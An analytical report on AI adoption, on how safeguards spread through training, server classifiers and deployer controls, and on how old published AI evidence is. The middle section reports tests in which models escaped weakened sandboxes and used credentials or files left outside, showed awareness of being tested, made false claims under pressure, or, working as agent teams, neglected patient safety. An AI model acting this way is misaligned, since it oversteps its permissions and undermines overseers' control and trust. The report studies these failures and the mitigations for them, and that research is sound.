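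Narayanan and Kapoor's list shows which methods organisations use, but not how long a better one has been available. If a transformer predicts re-arrest no better than regression does, a court loses nothing by keeping the old formula, and the formula's age is little evidence of how slowly courts adopt useful tools. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that chance limits how well anyone can predict some events, such as elections. If testing is what keeps newer models out of courts and welfare offices, better tests should bring them in, but if the outcomes are simply hard to predict, newer models may never replace regression there.

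The list also leaves out less formal uses of AI that can influence decisions. For example, a caseworker may ask a chatbot to summarise a family's file before reading the official risk score. The score still comes from a regression formula, but a language model has affected what the caseworker knows about the family.

### How Epic's sepsis tool failed

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the testing problem is a tool from Epic, which makes software for hospital records. The tool was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

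One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so in old records a prescription strongly suggests that the patient had it. A model trained on those records learns to rely on prescriptions, and it scores well when its makers test it on more old records. But a warning is useful only before the doctor has acted, when there is no prescription yet. Data scientists call this problem leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

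Suppose that a model catches every sepsis patient whose record shows antibiotics and a third of the others. If 60 out of 100 past patients had the prescription on record, the model catches all 60 of them and about 13 of the remaining 40. Its makers report that it finds 73% of cases. On the ward, it finds only a third of the patients whom doctors haven't already started treating. (Apart from the one-third, these numbers are invented.)

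The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that complex models are hard to test. It is weaker evidence for their claim that strong safety limits already slow adoption, because hospitals were using the tool when its failures became known.

### Faster adoption in 2026

Health care has caught up with the average American business in using AI. In Kent Applied's tracker, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, while the share of all businesses using it rose from 17.3% to 24.6%.

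These figures are weak evidence of AI use in medical decisions, since a clinic that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts as a user. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that sales and marketing was the most common use among adopters in all sectors, at 52%, and that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Use is much lower in work closer to patients. Equitable Growth puts the rate at 10.4% for licensed practical and vocational nurses and 16.8% for medical secretaries and administrative assistants, although a common method of predicting adoption from the content of a job put the secretaries and assistants at 61%.

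Lawyers have quickly taken up AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that between February and the summer, the number of people using its Codex agent each week grew 108-fold in business customers' legal work and fivefold in engineering. OpenAI gives only the growth, so the legal figure could mean a rise from 10 users to 1,080. Equitable Growth also found that workers use AI to research laws and precedents more than predicted. A lawyer can check this preparatory work before it affects a client.

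A pilot in Utah goes further by letting an AI system make the medical decision itself. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that on 5 October the state began letting a system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

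A little statistics shows what these stages can establish. If a fraction p of prescriptions are bad, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

p ≈ 3/n

If physicians found no errors for the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be 3%, and after 500 patients without an error it could still be 0.6%. To show that fewer than one prescription in 10,000 is wrong, they would need to check about 30,000 without finding an error. An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for chemotherapy, so the same method would take far longer for chemotherapy.

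The Utah pilot started less than four years after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of decades before any consequential use. But the pilot covers only one condition in one state, and the gap between a first authorised use and use by most clinics could still be very long.

### What slows organisations down

Regulation's effect on the pace of AI adoption is most visible in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and to the European Union's AI Act, which imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems. Governments can change such limits quickly, as Utah did.

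Fear of liability can stop a project that no rule forbids. An executive at the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that anyone who might be liable further down the chain is stopping. Banks, for instance, worry about having to pay when an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. A better model would reduce that risk, but the bank would still need to know who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

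Much of the knowledge people use in an organisation is tacit, meaning they haven't written it down. An experienced loan officer may know that the town's largest employer lays people off every winter, but a model can't learn this from the bank's documents because no form records it. What a model learns at one bank also may not help at another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each sector, and sometimes each organisation, therefore has to go through its own trial and error.

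The need for reliability slows adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the work well. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to gather experience on real roads and could expand their trials only as fast as safety allowed.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives two reasons why these limits might not apply to AI. AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to reorganise. Fast-moving newcomers could also take business from cautious firms, as Uber did from taxi companies. The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Ramp's heaviest spenders are mostly venture-backed companies, but in McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those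 with at least $1 billion in revenue and stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

### Inside an AI laboratory

Researchers at AI developers face few of these obstacles. They know the models well, and much of their work is code, which a computer can often check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

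*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and that some used up to $23,000. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) indicates roughly how recent this level of use is.

At 21 working days a month, the median researcher's use comes to about $50,000. That is roughly five times the $10,200 a month per employee typical of Ramp's top 1% of firms, and 3,000 times the $16.32 at its median firm. The comparison exaggerates the difference because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and Ramp divides each firm's spending among all employees.

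Heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily lead to more research. In September OpenAI reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown a matching rise in scientific output. Researchers ran more experiments, but they also had much more computing power. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

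### What an average describes

A few heavy users dominate the averages in surveys, as they do in Ramp's payment data. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that firms expect to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, though more than half expect to spend $200 or less. The average would have been $3,108 if the researchers had not capped the highest 1% of answers at the 99th percentile.

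Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* covers July, before spending reached the figures given above. The median firm spent $11.38 per employee that month, or about $137 a year, which is consistent with the executives' answers. The top 10% of firms spent $611 per employee that month, and the top 1% spent $7,450.

Suppose an economy has 100 firms of equal size. One spends $7,450 per employee per month on AI, nine spend $611 and the other 90 spend $11.38. The average is about $140, roughly 12 times what each of those 90 firms spends per employee. If the top firm doubles its spending, the average rises by 53%, even though the other 99 spend the same as before. If the bottom 90 firms all double theirs, the average rises by only 7%.

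The gap is growing even among firms that can use the same models. OpenAI compared the tenth of its business customers that use AI most intensively with those near the middle. In January the top tenth generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user, and by June 8.3 times as many. Agents produce far more text than chatbots, so the top tenth's lead in useful work has not necessarily tripled.

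A count of adopters avoids this distortion but does not show new uses by existing adopters. If every clinic that already writes letters with a chatbot also let a model prescribe acne cream, the adoption rate would not change. Average spending would barely rise, because the new use might add a few dollars a month to each clinic's bill.

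## How safeguards reach deployed systems

A clinic that switches to a new model gets some safeguards with it and has to build others itself. How fast a safeguard spreads depends mostly on where in the system it is built, because that determines who has to act before it protects anyone.

| Where the safeguard sits | Examples | Who has to act | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's parameters | Training to refuse harmful requests or respect limits on access | Each user, by changing version, unless the developer does it for them | People on older versions |
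| On the developer's servers | Misuse classifiers, monitoring, account bans | The developer, once for all its customers | People running downloaded weights |
| In the deployer's own system | Permissions, logs, human review, incident response | Each deployer separately | Every other organisation |

### Training reaches only those who change version

A developer that finds its model misbehaving can change how it trains the next version. The old version's parameters stay the same, so anyone still using it doesn't get the improvement.

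In Anthropic's tests, three newer models used material from outside their sandbox far less often than Claude Mythos 5 did. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports an evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

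*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a separate Anthropic test. Siren gives models routine software tasks in 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful, such as a password or a file, left just outside. In 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5 used this material in ways that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The newer models still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so they had mostly learned to leave alone what they found there.

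Anthropic ran the Siren models without the safeguards used in its products, so better classifiers can't explain the improvement. Anthropic hasn't fully established the cause, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026). Anthropic's researchers think example data and practice at respecting boundaries during reinforcement learning probably helped.

The newer models may also have behaved better because they noticed they were being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of this awareness shaping Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, yet Mythos 5.1's rate of misuse in Siren was at least eight times as high as Opus 5.5's. Awareness is therefore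 unlikely to account for most of the improvement, although the audits and Siren used different scenarios.

The consequences for an older version's users depend on how quickly they move. Suppose everyone on Mythos 5 moves to Mythos 5.2 with the six-week half-life that Vercel found for models on its gateway. The average rate of using outside material, w weeks after the new release, is then:

average rate = 3.1% + 35.9% × 2^(−w/6)

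The rate falls to 21% after six weeks and 5.3% after 24. By then 6% of users are still on Mythos 5, but if everyone does the same amount of work, they account for 46% of the remaining cases. If users instead upgrade at random, once a year on average, the rate after 24 weeks is still 26%. These rates come from scenarios built to tempt the model, so they don't predict how often real agents leave their sandboxes. But they show how the average across users can be low while a small group accounts for nearly half of the cases.

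A newer version can also be worse in some respects. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some situations, it more often followed instructions to assert claims it could identify as false. But it was better than Mythos 5 at leaving outside material alone, so a deployer choosing a version for safety has to know which kind of failure it cares about.

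### Server-side safeguards reach everyone at once

When someone uses a closed model, the request goes to the developer's computers, where other programs can inspect it. A misuse classifier estimates whether the request or the model's answer belongs to a prohibited category. If the classifier flags either one, the developer can refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model. Developers also monitor requests over a longer period, looking for patterns so that staff can investigate or close an account.

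Anthropic released one model under two names, which shows that these protections are separate from the parameters. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. The older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked security requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

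A developer can change a safeguard within days. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks. The card covered a safeguard for requests for help developing frontier language models. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced that safeguard, without customers having to install anything, and had revised the card to reflect the change. The new version sends these requests to an Opus model, according to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*.

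A developer can loosen protection just as quickly. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but outsiders can't verify this from the number of blocks. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks only 450 of the same requests. If it still blocks all 50 dangerous ones, the 550 it now allows are all harmless. But the drop would also be 55% if it blocked only 20 of the dangerous requests and let the other 30 through.

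Server-side protection ends when someone downloads the weights. Requests then run on the user's own machines, so the developer's classifiers can't block them, and its staff have no records to review or account to close. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but each user decides whether to run it. AISI found open-weight models that matched the hacking skill of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Such models lack the server-side protection that the closed models had.

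### What developers publish about their safeguards

A deployer needs to know what the developer has already covered before deciding what to add. Many large developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. METR counted twelve developers with such a framework in 2025, but this count does not measure whether their safeguards work.

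*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third annual edition of a Stanford-led project, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. It assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time and added indicators on how developers acquire data, how people use the models and how developers monitor them. This was the first revision of the indicators since the index began in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Meta was already in the index, so new entrants can't explain its fall from 60 to 31, though the new indicators may explain some of it.

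Few of the 13 companies score near the average. Stanford University (2025) groups their scores into clusters around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM scoring highest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling to businesses are considerably more open than the rest. The four companies that sell only to businesses received, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing what goes into building a model. This may be because corporate customers demand the information, but four companies are too few to tell.

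A hospital that buys an agent often buys it from a company that didn't train the underlying model. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that the makers of 25 disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and that 23 had no public information about outside testing. Some of those companies may have tested their agents and kept the results private. Their customers can't tell, so they have to test the agents themselves or use them without test results.

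Neither index measures how well a safeguard works, so a company that carefully describes a weak monitoring team could outscore one that says nothing about an excellent team.

### Each deployer has to build its own controls

A bank that wants an agent to handle loan applications has to set permissions that let the agent read an applicant's file but not change the bank's lending rules. It needs logs of what the agent read and did. Doubtful decisions have to go to someone with the time and authority to overturn them. The bank also needs an incident plan, so that whoever notices a run of wrong refusals knows how to switch the agent off and which applicants to contact.

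The developer can offer tools for safeguards, but it can't decide who at a bank may overrule the AI agent, or hire that person. Each bank that deploys the agent has to make these decisions for itself.

Some effective deployer controls take little effort to add. O'Rahilly and Kaviani added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the instructions each model received. One rule was to stop and say so when the task needed something the model hadn't been given. These additions made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Giving them a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. Anthropic's "auto mode", a feature of many of its products, checks an agent's actions before they run. With the added instructions, the reporting tool and auto mode all in place, the models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios.

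With all three controls in place, Mythos 5 misused outside material in 0.1% of scenarios, down from 25.8%. The newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios without these controls. At least in this test, a deployer that had to keep an old version could more than offset the difference by adding its own controls. The sandboxes were still insecure, and Anthropic cautions that the controls do not replace fixing them.

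Deployers can also make a model's behaviour worse without meaning to. Some Siren instructions gave the agent wide powers over its host computer, or asked for an exhaustive search and a list of everything it had looked at. Removing that text lowered the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six points. An administrator who writes "you have full control of this server" so that the agent won't stop to ask questions may undo some of its training.

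### One model, alone and in a team

Deployers also decide how many agents to use and how to divide the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects safety. With each of five Claude models, they gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine. In each team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't talk to each other.

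In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had 400 past patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

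No program could meet both goals. At $1,000 per patient, a program could treat only 14 of the 100 patients, half of the 28 with sepsis. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than those of an agent working alone. The gap was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, at 59 percentage points. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to trade off views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

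Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it was missing patients. A coder asked to write one module tended to stay within that module, which is often what a user wants from an agent.

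The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. The table gives their estimates of how each one compared with the ordinary team on the sepsis task, across all five models. The last column shows the gain that remains after they account for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
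|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. Most of the lead's effect disappears in the last column, which suggests that the lead helped by getting the team to test and repair the program. The document, which set out the manager's safety requirements for everyone, hardly changed how often the team tested or repaired the program. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each coder's own choices more cautious.

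The gain from a group chat was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole program. Combining the lead and the document worked best in both tasks, although with Opus 4.6 the recommender still fell eight points short of the single agent.

In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some with harmless requests and some with unethical ones, such as evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. Before an ethics lead was added, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models.

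These experiments are good evidence that a deployer can change a system's safety a great deal without changing the model, but weaker evidence about the cause. Runs in which agents test the program may also differ in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already had each run's outcome when it labelled the agents' behaviour, although it had to quote evidence for every label. In the recommender task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

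The single agent is also a debatable standard. A program that misses more sepsis cases costs less, so the teams were partly following the instruction about cost. A hospital would still want to know that reorganising its agents had made them give more weight to cost and less to patients, and testing the model on its own wouldn't reveal this. All the models were Claude models, so nobody yet knows whether teams of other developers' models behave the same way.

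### Written policies and working controls

A policy can require a safeguard that doesn't change the outcome when something goes wrong. The review step in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams would satisfy an auditor who asked whether anyone checked the work, but it didn't reliably make the result safer. The safety document, also a written policy, helped somewhat, and the team did better when one agent also had the job of enforcing it.

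Human review can fail when reviewers have too little time for each case. Suppose a bank's policy is that a person examines every loan the model refuses, and the model refuses 1,000 a day. At five minutes each, that takes 83 hours, or more than ten full-time reviewers. If the bank has only two, they have about 58 seconds per case, and they can comply with the policy by clicking "confirm" every time.

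The protection a control gives across all deployers is roughly the product of three shares:

protection = a × c × d

The share of bad cases a control prevents is a × c × d, where a is the share of deployers that have the control, c is the share of relevant cases it covers, and d is the share of bad cases it catches among those. For example, if 60% of banks have human review, those banks review half of their refusals, and reviewers spot 40% of the wrongful ones they review, the control prevents 12% of wrongful refusals, assuming that banks handle similar numbers of cases. A survey of whether banks have human review would report 60%.

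The bank has to run a test to measure d. It can slip refusals that it knows are wrong into the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers overturn. For an incident plan, it can run a drill and time how long staff take to switch the agent off.

### Which safeguard lags anyone has measured

Data exist for two parts of the lag in safeguards built into the model. Release dates give the time between a version with a problem and one without it, such as the five months between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Gateway records show how quickly customers switch versions. Together, they give a rough estimate of the safeguard lag for software developers who use gateways, but not for hospitals or banks that buy finished products.

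The final step for a server-side safeguard, deployment, takes almost no time because the developer switches it on for everyone. Outsiders can tell how long a developer took to go from discovering a kind of misuse to having a defence against it only if the developer publishes both dates. No one has measured how long a safeguard takes to spread from one developer to its rivals. An annual transparency index could help with that if it used the same questions every year.

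No one has measured how long deployers' own controls take to spread. Neither the Census Bureau's survey nor Ramp's payment data can show whether anyone reviews a model's output. Car safety features took decades to spread and medical practices took years, but these are analogies rather than estimates of the lag for deployers' controls.

A study could measure one such lag by following a single control. The sandbox rules in Siren would be a good choice because they have a clear starting date, 24 November 2026, when Anthropic published the results. Researchers would draw a random sample of firms from a business register and find those that run agents able to execute commands. About 400 such firms would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. If one firm in twenty runs such agents and a quarter of firms reply, the researchers would have to contact 32,000 firms to get 400 responses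 from firms that run them.

Every three months, researchers would record whether each firm had a written policy on what its agents may access, whether the agents' instructions contained such rules, and whether an agent stopped and reported when the researchers left a harmless decoy outside its sandbox. They would separately count firms that already passed at the start. For the others, they would calculate a lag for each check, based on when the firm first passed it. The time between passing the first check and the third would be the delay between having a policy and having a control that works.

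Some firms will go out of business, stop using agents or still fail when the study ends. Leaving them out would make the lag look too short, because the slowest firms would be missing. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a trial, and their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, would work here too. It multiplies together the share of firms that still lack the control after each period:

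S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

In each period, n is the number of firms still in the study without the control, and d is the number that gain it. Suppose 40 of 400 firms gain the control in the first quarter, and 20 others then leave the study because they stop using agents. If 68 of the remaining 340 gain it in the second quarter, S, the estimated share still without the control, is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. An estimated 28% therefore have a working control after six months. The median lag is the time at which S falls to 50%.

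Repeated visits would remind firms to add the rules. The researchers could check for this by testing a new group of firms at the end and comparing it with the firms they had visited repeatedly. They should also record how many tasks each firm's agents carry out, since one large bank that fails the test may serve more people than a hundred small firms that pass.

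## How old the evidence about AI is when it appears

Risk assessors can't test every AI system themselves, so they rely on published studies, which have their own lags. Researchers choose a model, test it, write up the results and often wait months for peer review. Developers release new models in the meantime, and an assessor may not read the study until a year after publication.

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a University of Oxford study that found AI often gave people wrong health advice. Participants in the study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time the study appeared, ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2, which scores 24.5 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI. The newer model doesn't make the study wrong, because most of the bad advice came from how people asked their questions, which a better model wouldn't necessarily fix.

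### Months from release to publication

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median time from the release of the newest model tested to the study's appearance was 281 days, or about nine months, with a range of 11 to 939 days. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the models tested already had a successor in the same family.

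Peer review explains part of the delay. The median delay was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for review. But publishing quickly doesn't help if the model was already old when the study began. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, yet the newest model in the paper was already about 287 days old. Three preprints from 15 July 2026 covered only models that were at least 15 months old.

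Iacono picked the 40 studies for variety rather than at random and coded them alone, so 281 days is not an estimate for the whole field. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 11,628 medical research records. About half named a model that could be dated. Among these, the average age of the newest model named rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

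The most rigorous medical studies used the oldest models. In the median randomised trial, the newest model was 21 months old, compared with three months in the median preprint. Half of the trials that named a model didn't specify which version.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this difference to researchers' choice of model rather than to how long trials take. They found that 62% of trials tested a model family whose developer had stopped updating it, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other study designs.

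Their method can hide how long a trial took, though. If a trial names GPT-4, they assume it used the latest GPT-4 version available at publication, even if the researchers had finished testing an earlier version long before. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was current and took two years to publish would count as having chosen a discontinued model family. Only 22 trials tested families still in development. Trial length may therefore matter more than they conclude.

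### Distance from the frontier

A model's age doesn't show how capable it was compared with the alternatives. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured that directly. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and found 112,303 candidates from January 2022 to April 2026. A language model read the titles and abstracts and admitted 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,668 of these, they could calculate:

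gap = ECI of the best model available at the time of testing − ECI of the best model tested

The median gap was 10.45 points, and the gap grew by an average of 4.07 points with each later year of publication. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the models in published studies improved about two-thirds as fast.

The gap did not grow steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 onwards. Very old models account for many of the largest recent gaps. In 983 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model was GPT-3.5 or older, and the median gap in those papers was 29 points.

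Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts: older models, cheaper versions of models, and unreported settings. The first two add to the ECI gap. Researchers in 2026 may test a model from 2024, or test GPT-4o mini when the stronger GPT-4o is available.

In 4,014 papers, the model tested had a better, more expensive sibling, meaning a model from the same family released within 90 days of it. The median difference between the two was 12.63 points. This doesn't show how common the problem is, because the sample includes only papers where a better sibling existed. The median also depends heavily on one comparison, between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which accounts for 2,588 of the papers. Moving GPT-4's release date by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, put many of those pairs outside the 90-day limit and lowered the median to 8.54.

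The ECI gap doesn't account for unreported test settings. A test with reasoning or web search switched off may miss much of what a recent model can do. Among papers on models that can reason, only 21% of those with readable full text disclosed whether reasoning was on, and only 2.2% of abstracts did. Small losses can also compound. If nine settings each independently reduce a model's performance by 10%, only 39% of its original performance remains.

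### Most test dates are guesses

To calculate the gap, Gringras and Salahshoor needed the date of each test. Only 18.4% of the full texts they could read gave one. For every other paper, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap | Growth per year |
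|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points | 6.03 points |
| 90 days | 12.63 points | 5.12 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points | 4.07 points |
| 270 days | 7.74 points | 3.07 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points | 1.83 points |

The median paper is behind the frontier under every assumption, but the gap varies almost fourfold. In the 746 papers that state a test date and have a scored model, the median gap is 3.52 points. This is close to the bottom row, as expected if testing usually took place about a year before publication.

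The papers with dates are also atypical. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of only a quarter of the papers, and those came disproportionately from medicine and from 2023 and 2024. The gap was unusually small in 2024. Researchers who record their dates may also choose models more carefully. The true median is probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points, and the data don't narrow it much further.

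Assuming the same 180-day delay for every paper also distorts comparisons between journal articles and preprints. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints. But the assumed delay is probably too short for many journal articles, which makes their gap look too large, and too long for many preprints, which makes theirs look too small.

Another problem is that 1,897 papers named their main model only as "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that this meant GPT-3.5 Turbo, whatever the date. When they instead assumed the best model then available in ChatGPT, including to paying users, the median gap for the whole sample fell to 2.21 points, which is probably too small. They found the actual OpenAI model named in the full text of 189 of these papers. Their original assumption had overstated the gap in 119 of the 189 and understated it in none, but correcting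 those papers left the overall median at 10.45 points.

### From points to months

Epoch AI has measured frontier progress of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 10.45 points equals about nine months of progress and a gap of 3.52 points about three months.

The conversion fails for earlier models because the frontier wasn't rising at that rate. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. Researchers who tested GPT-4 on the day Claude 3 Opus came out were using a model 0.3 points behind. That gap converts to eight days, although GPT-4 was almost a year old.

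The gap can also make a model seem older than it is. A test of GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was the frontier gives a gap of 12.63 points, or eleven months. But the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Gringras and Salahshoor use came out three months after GPT-4, so the gap reflects a cheaper model rather than an older one. About one paper in ten has exactly this gap.

This nine-month figure matches Iacono's median only by coincidence, because Iacono measured a model's age at publication, while Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind the frontier it was when tested.

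An assessor has to add the time that has passed since the test:

gap when read = gap at testing + 14 × years since testing

Suppose researchers test a model in December 2025 and publish the results in June 2026, and an assessor reads them in December 2026. If the model was 10.45 points behind the frontier when tested, it is now about 24.5 points, or 21 months, behind. If it was 3.52 points behind, it is now about 17.5 points, or 15 months, behind. The year since the test accounts for more than half of the lag in both cases, so an assessor can learn a lot from the test date even without knowing how the model compared with its rivals.

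A gap this large can reverse a study's conclusion. If the model in the study solved 20% of the tasks and the gap is 24.5 points, the ECI formula predicts that a current frontier model would solve 64% on a test with WeirdML's slope and 98% on one with ARC-AGI's. With a 17.5-point gap, the predictions are 50% and 91%. A medical or legal test would have its own slope, and scores might hardly change if the failures came from how people phrased their questions.

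### The frontier or the systems in use

Old evidence usually understates what frontier models can do. An assessor who reads that models fail at a dangerous task may conclude that the danger is years away, even if a current model can already do the task. Findings that models succeed at a task stay accurate longer, because newer models can usually do what older ones could.

Evidence about an older model may still describe the systems in use quite well. GPT-4o was the most common main model in Gringras and Salahshoor's papers in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. It was also the most common model in the requests that Datadog examined in March 2026. A study of GPT-4o's errors was therefore still relevant to people using the many products that companies had built on GPT-4o and never updated, though it was out of date for people using ChatGPT. Similarly, Anthropic's sandbox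 results for Claude Mythos 5 still matter to anyone who hasn't upgraded from that model.

Nobody has measured how far the models in published studies are from the models people use. Gringras and Salahshoor planned a related comparison that used the best moderately priced model instead of the best model overall, but didn't carry it out because they lacked past prices for each model.

Readers often can't tell from an abstract which systems a study is about. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the share has been rising. They didn't find that papers with negative conclusions tested models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones. They didn't rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model.

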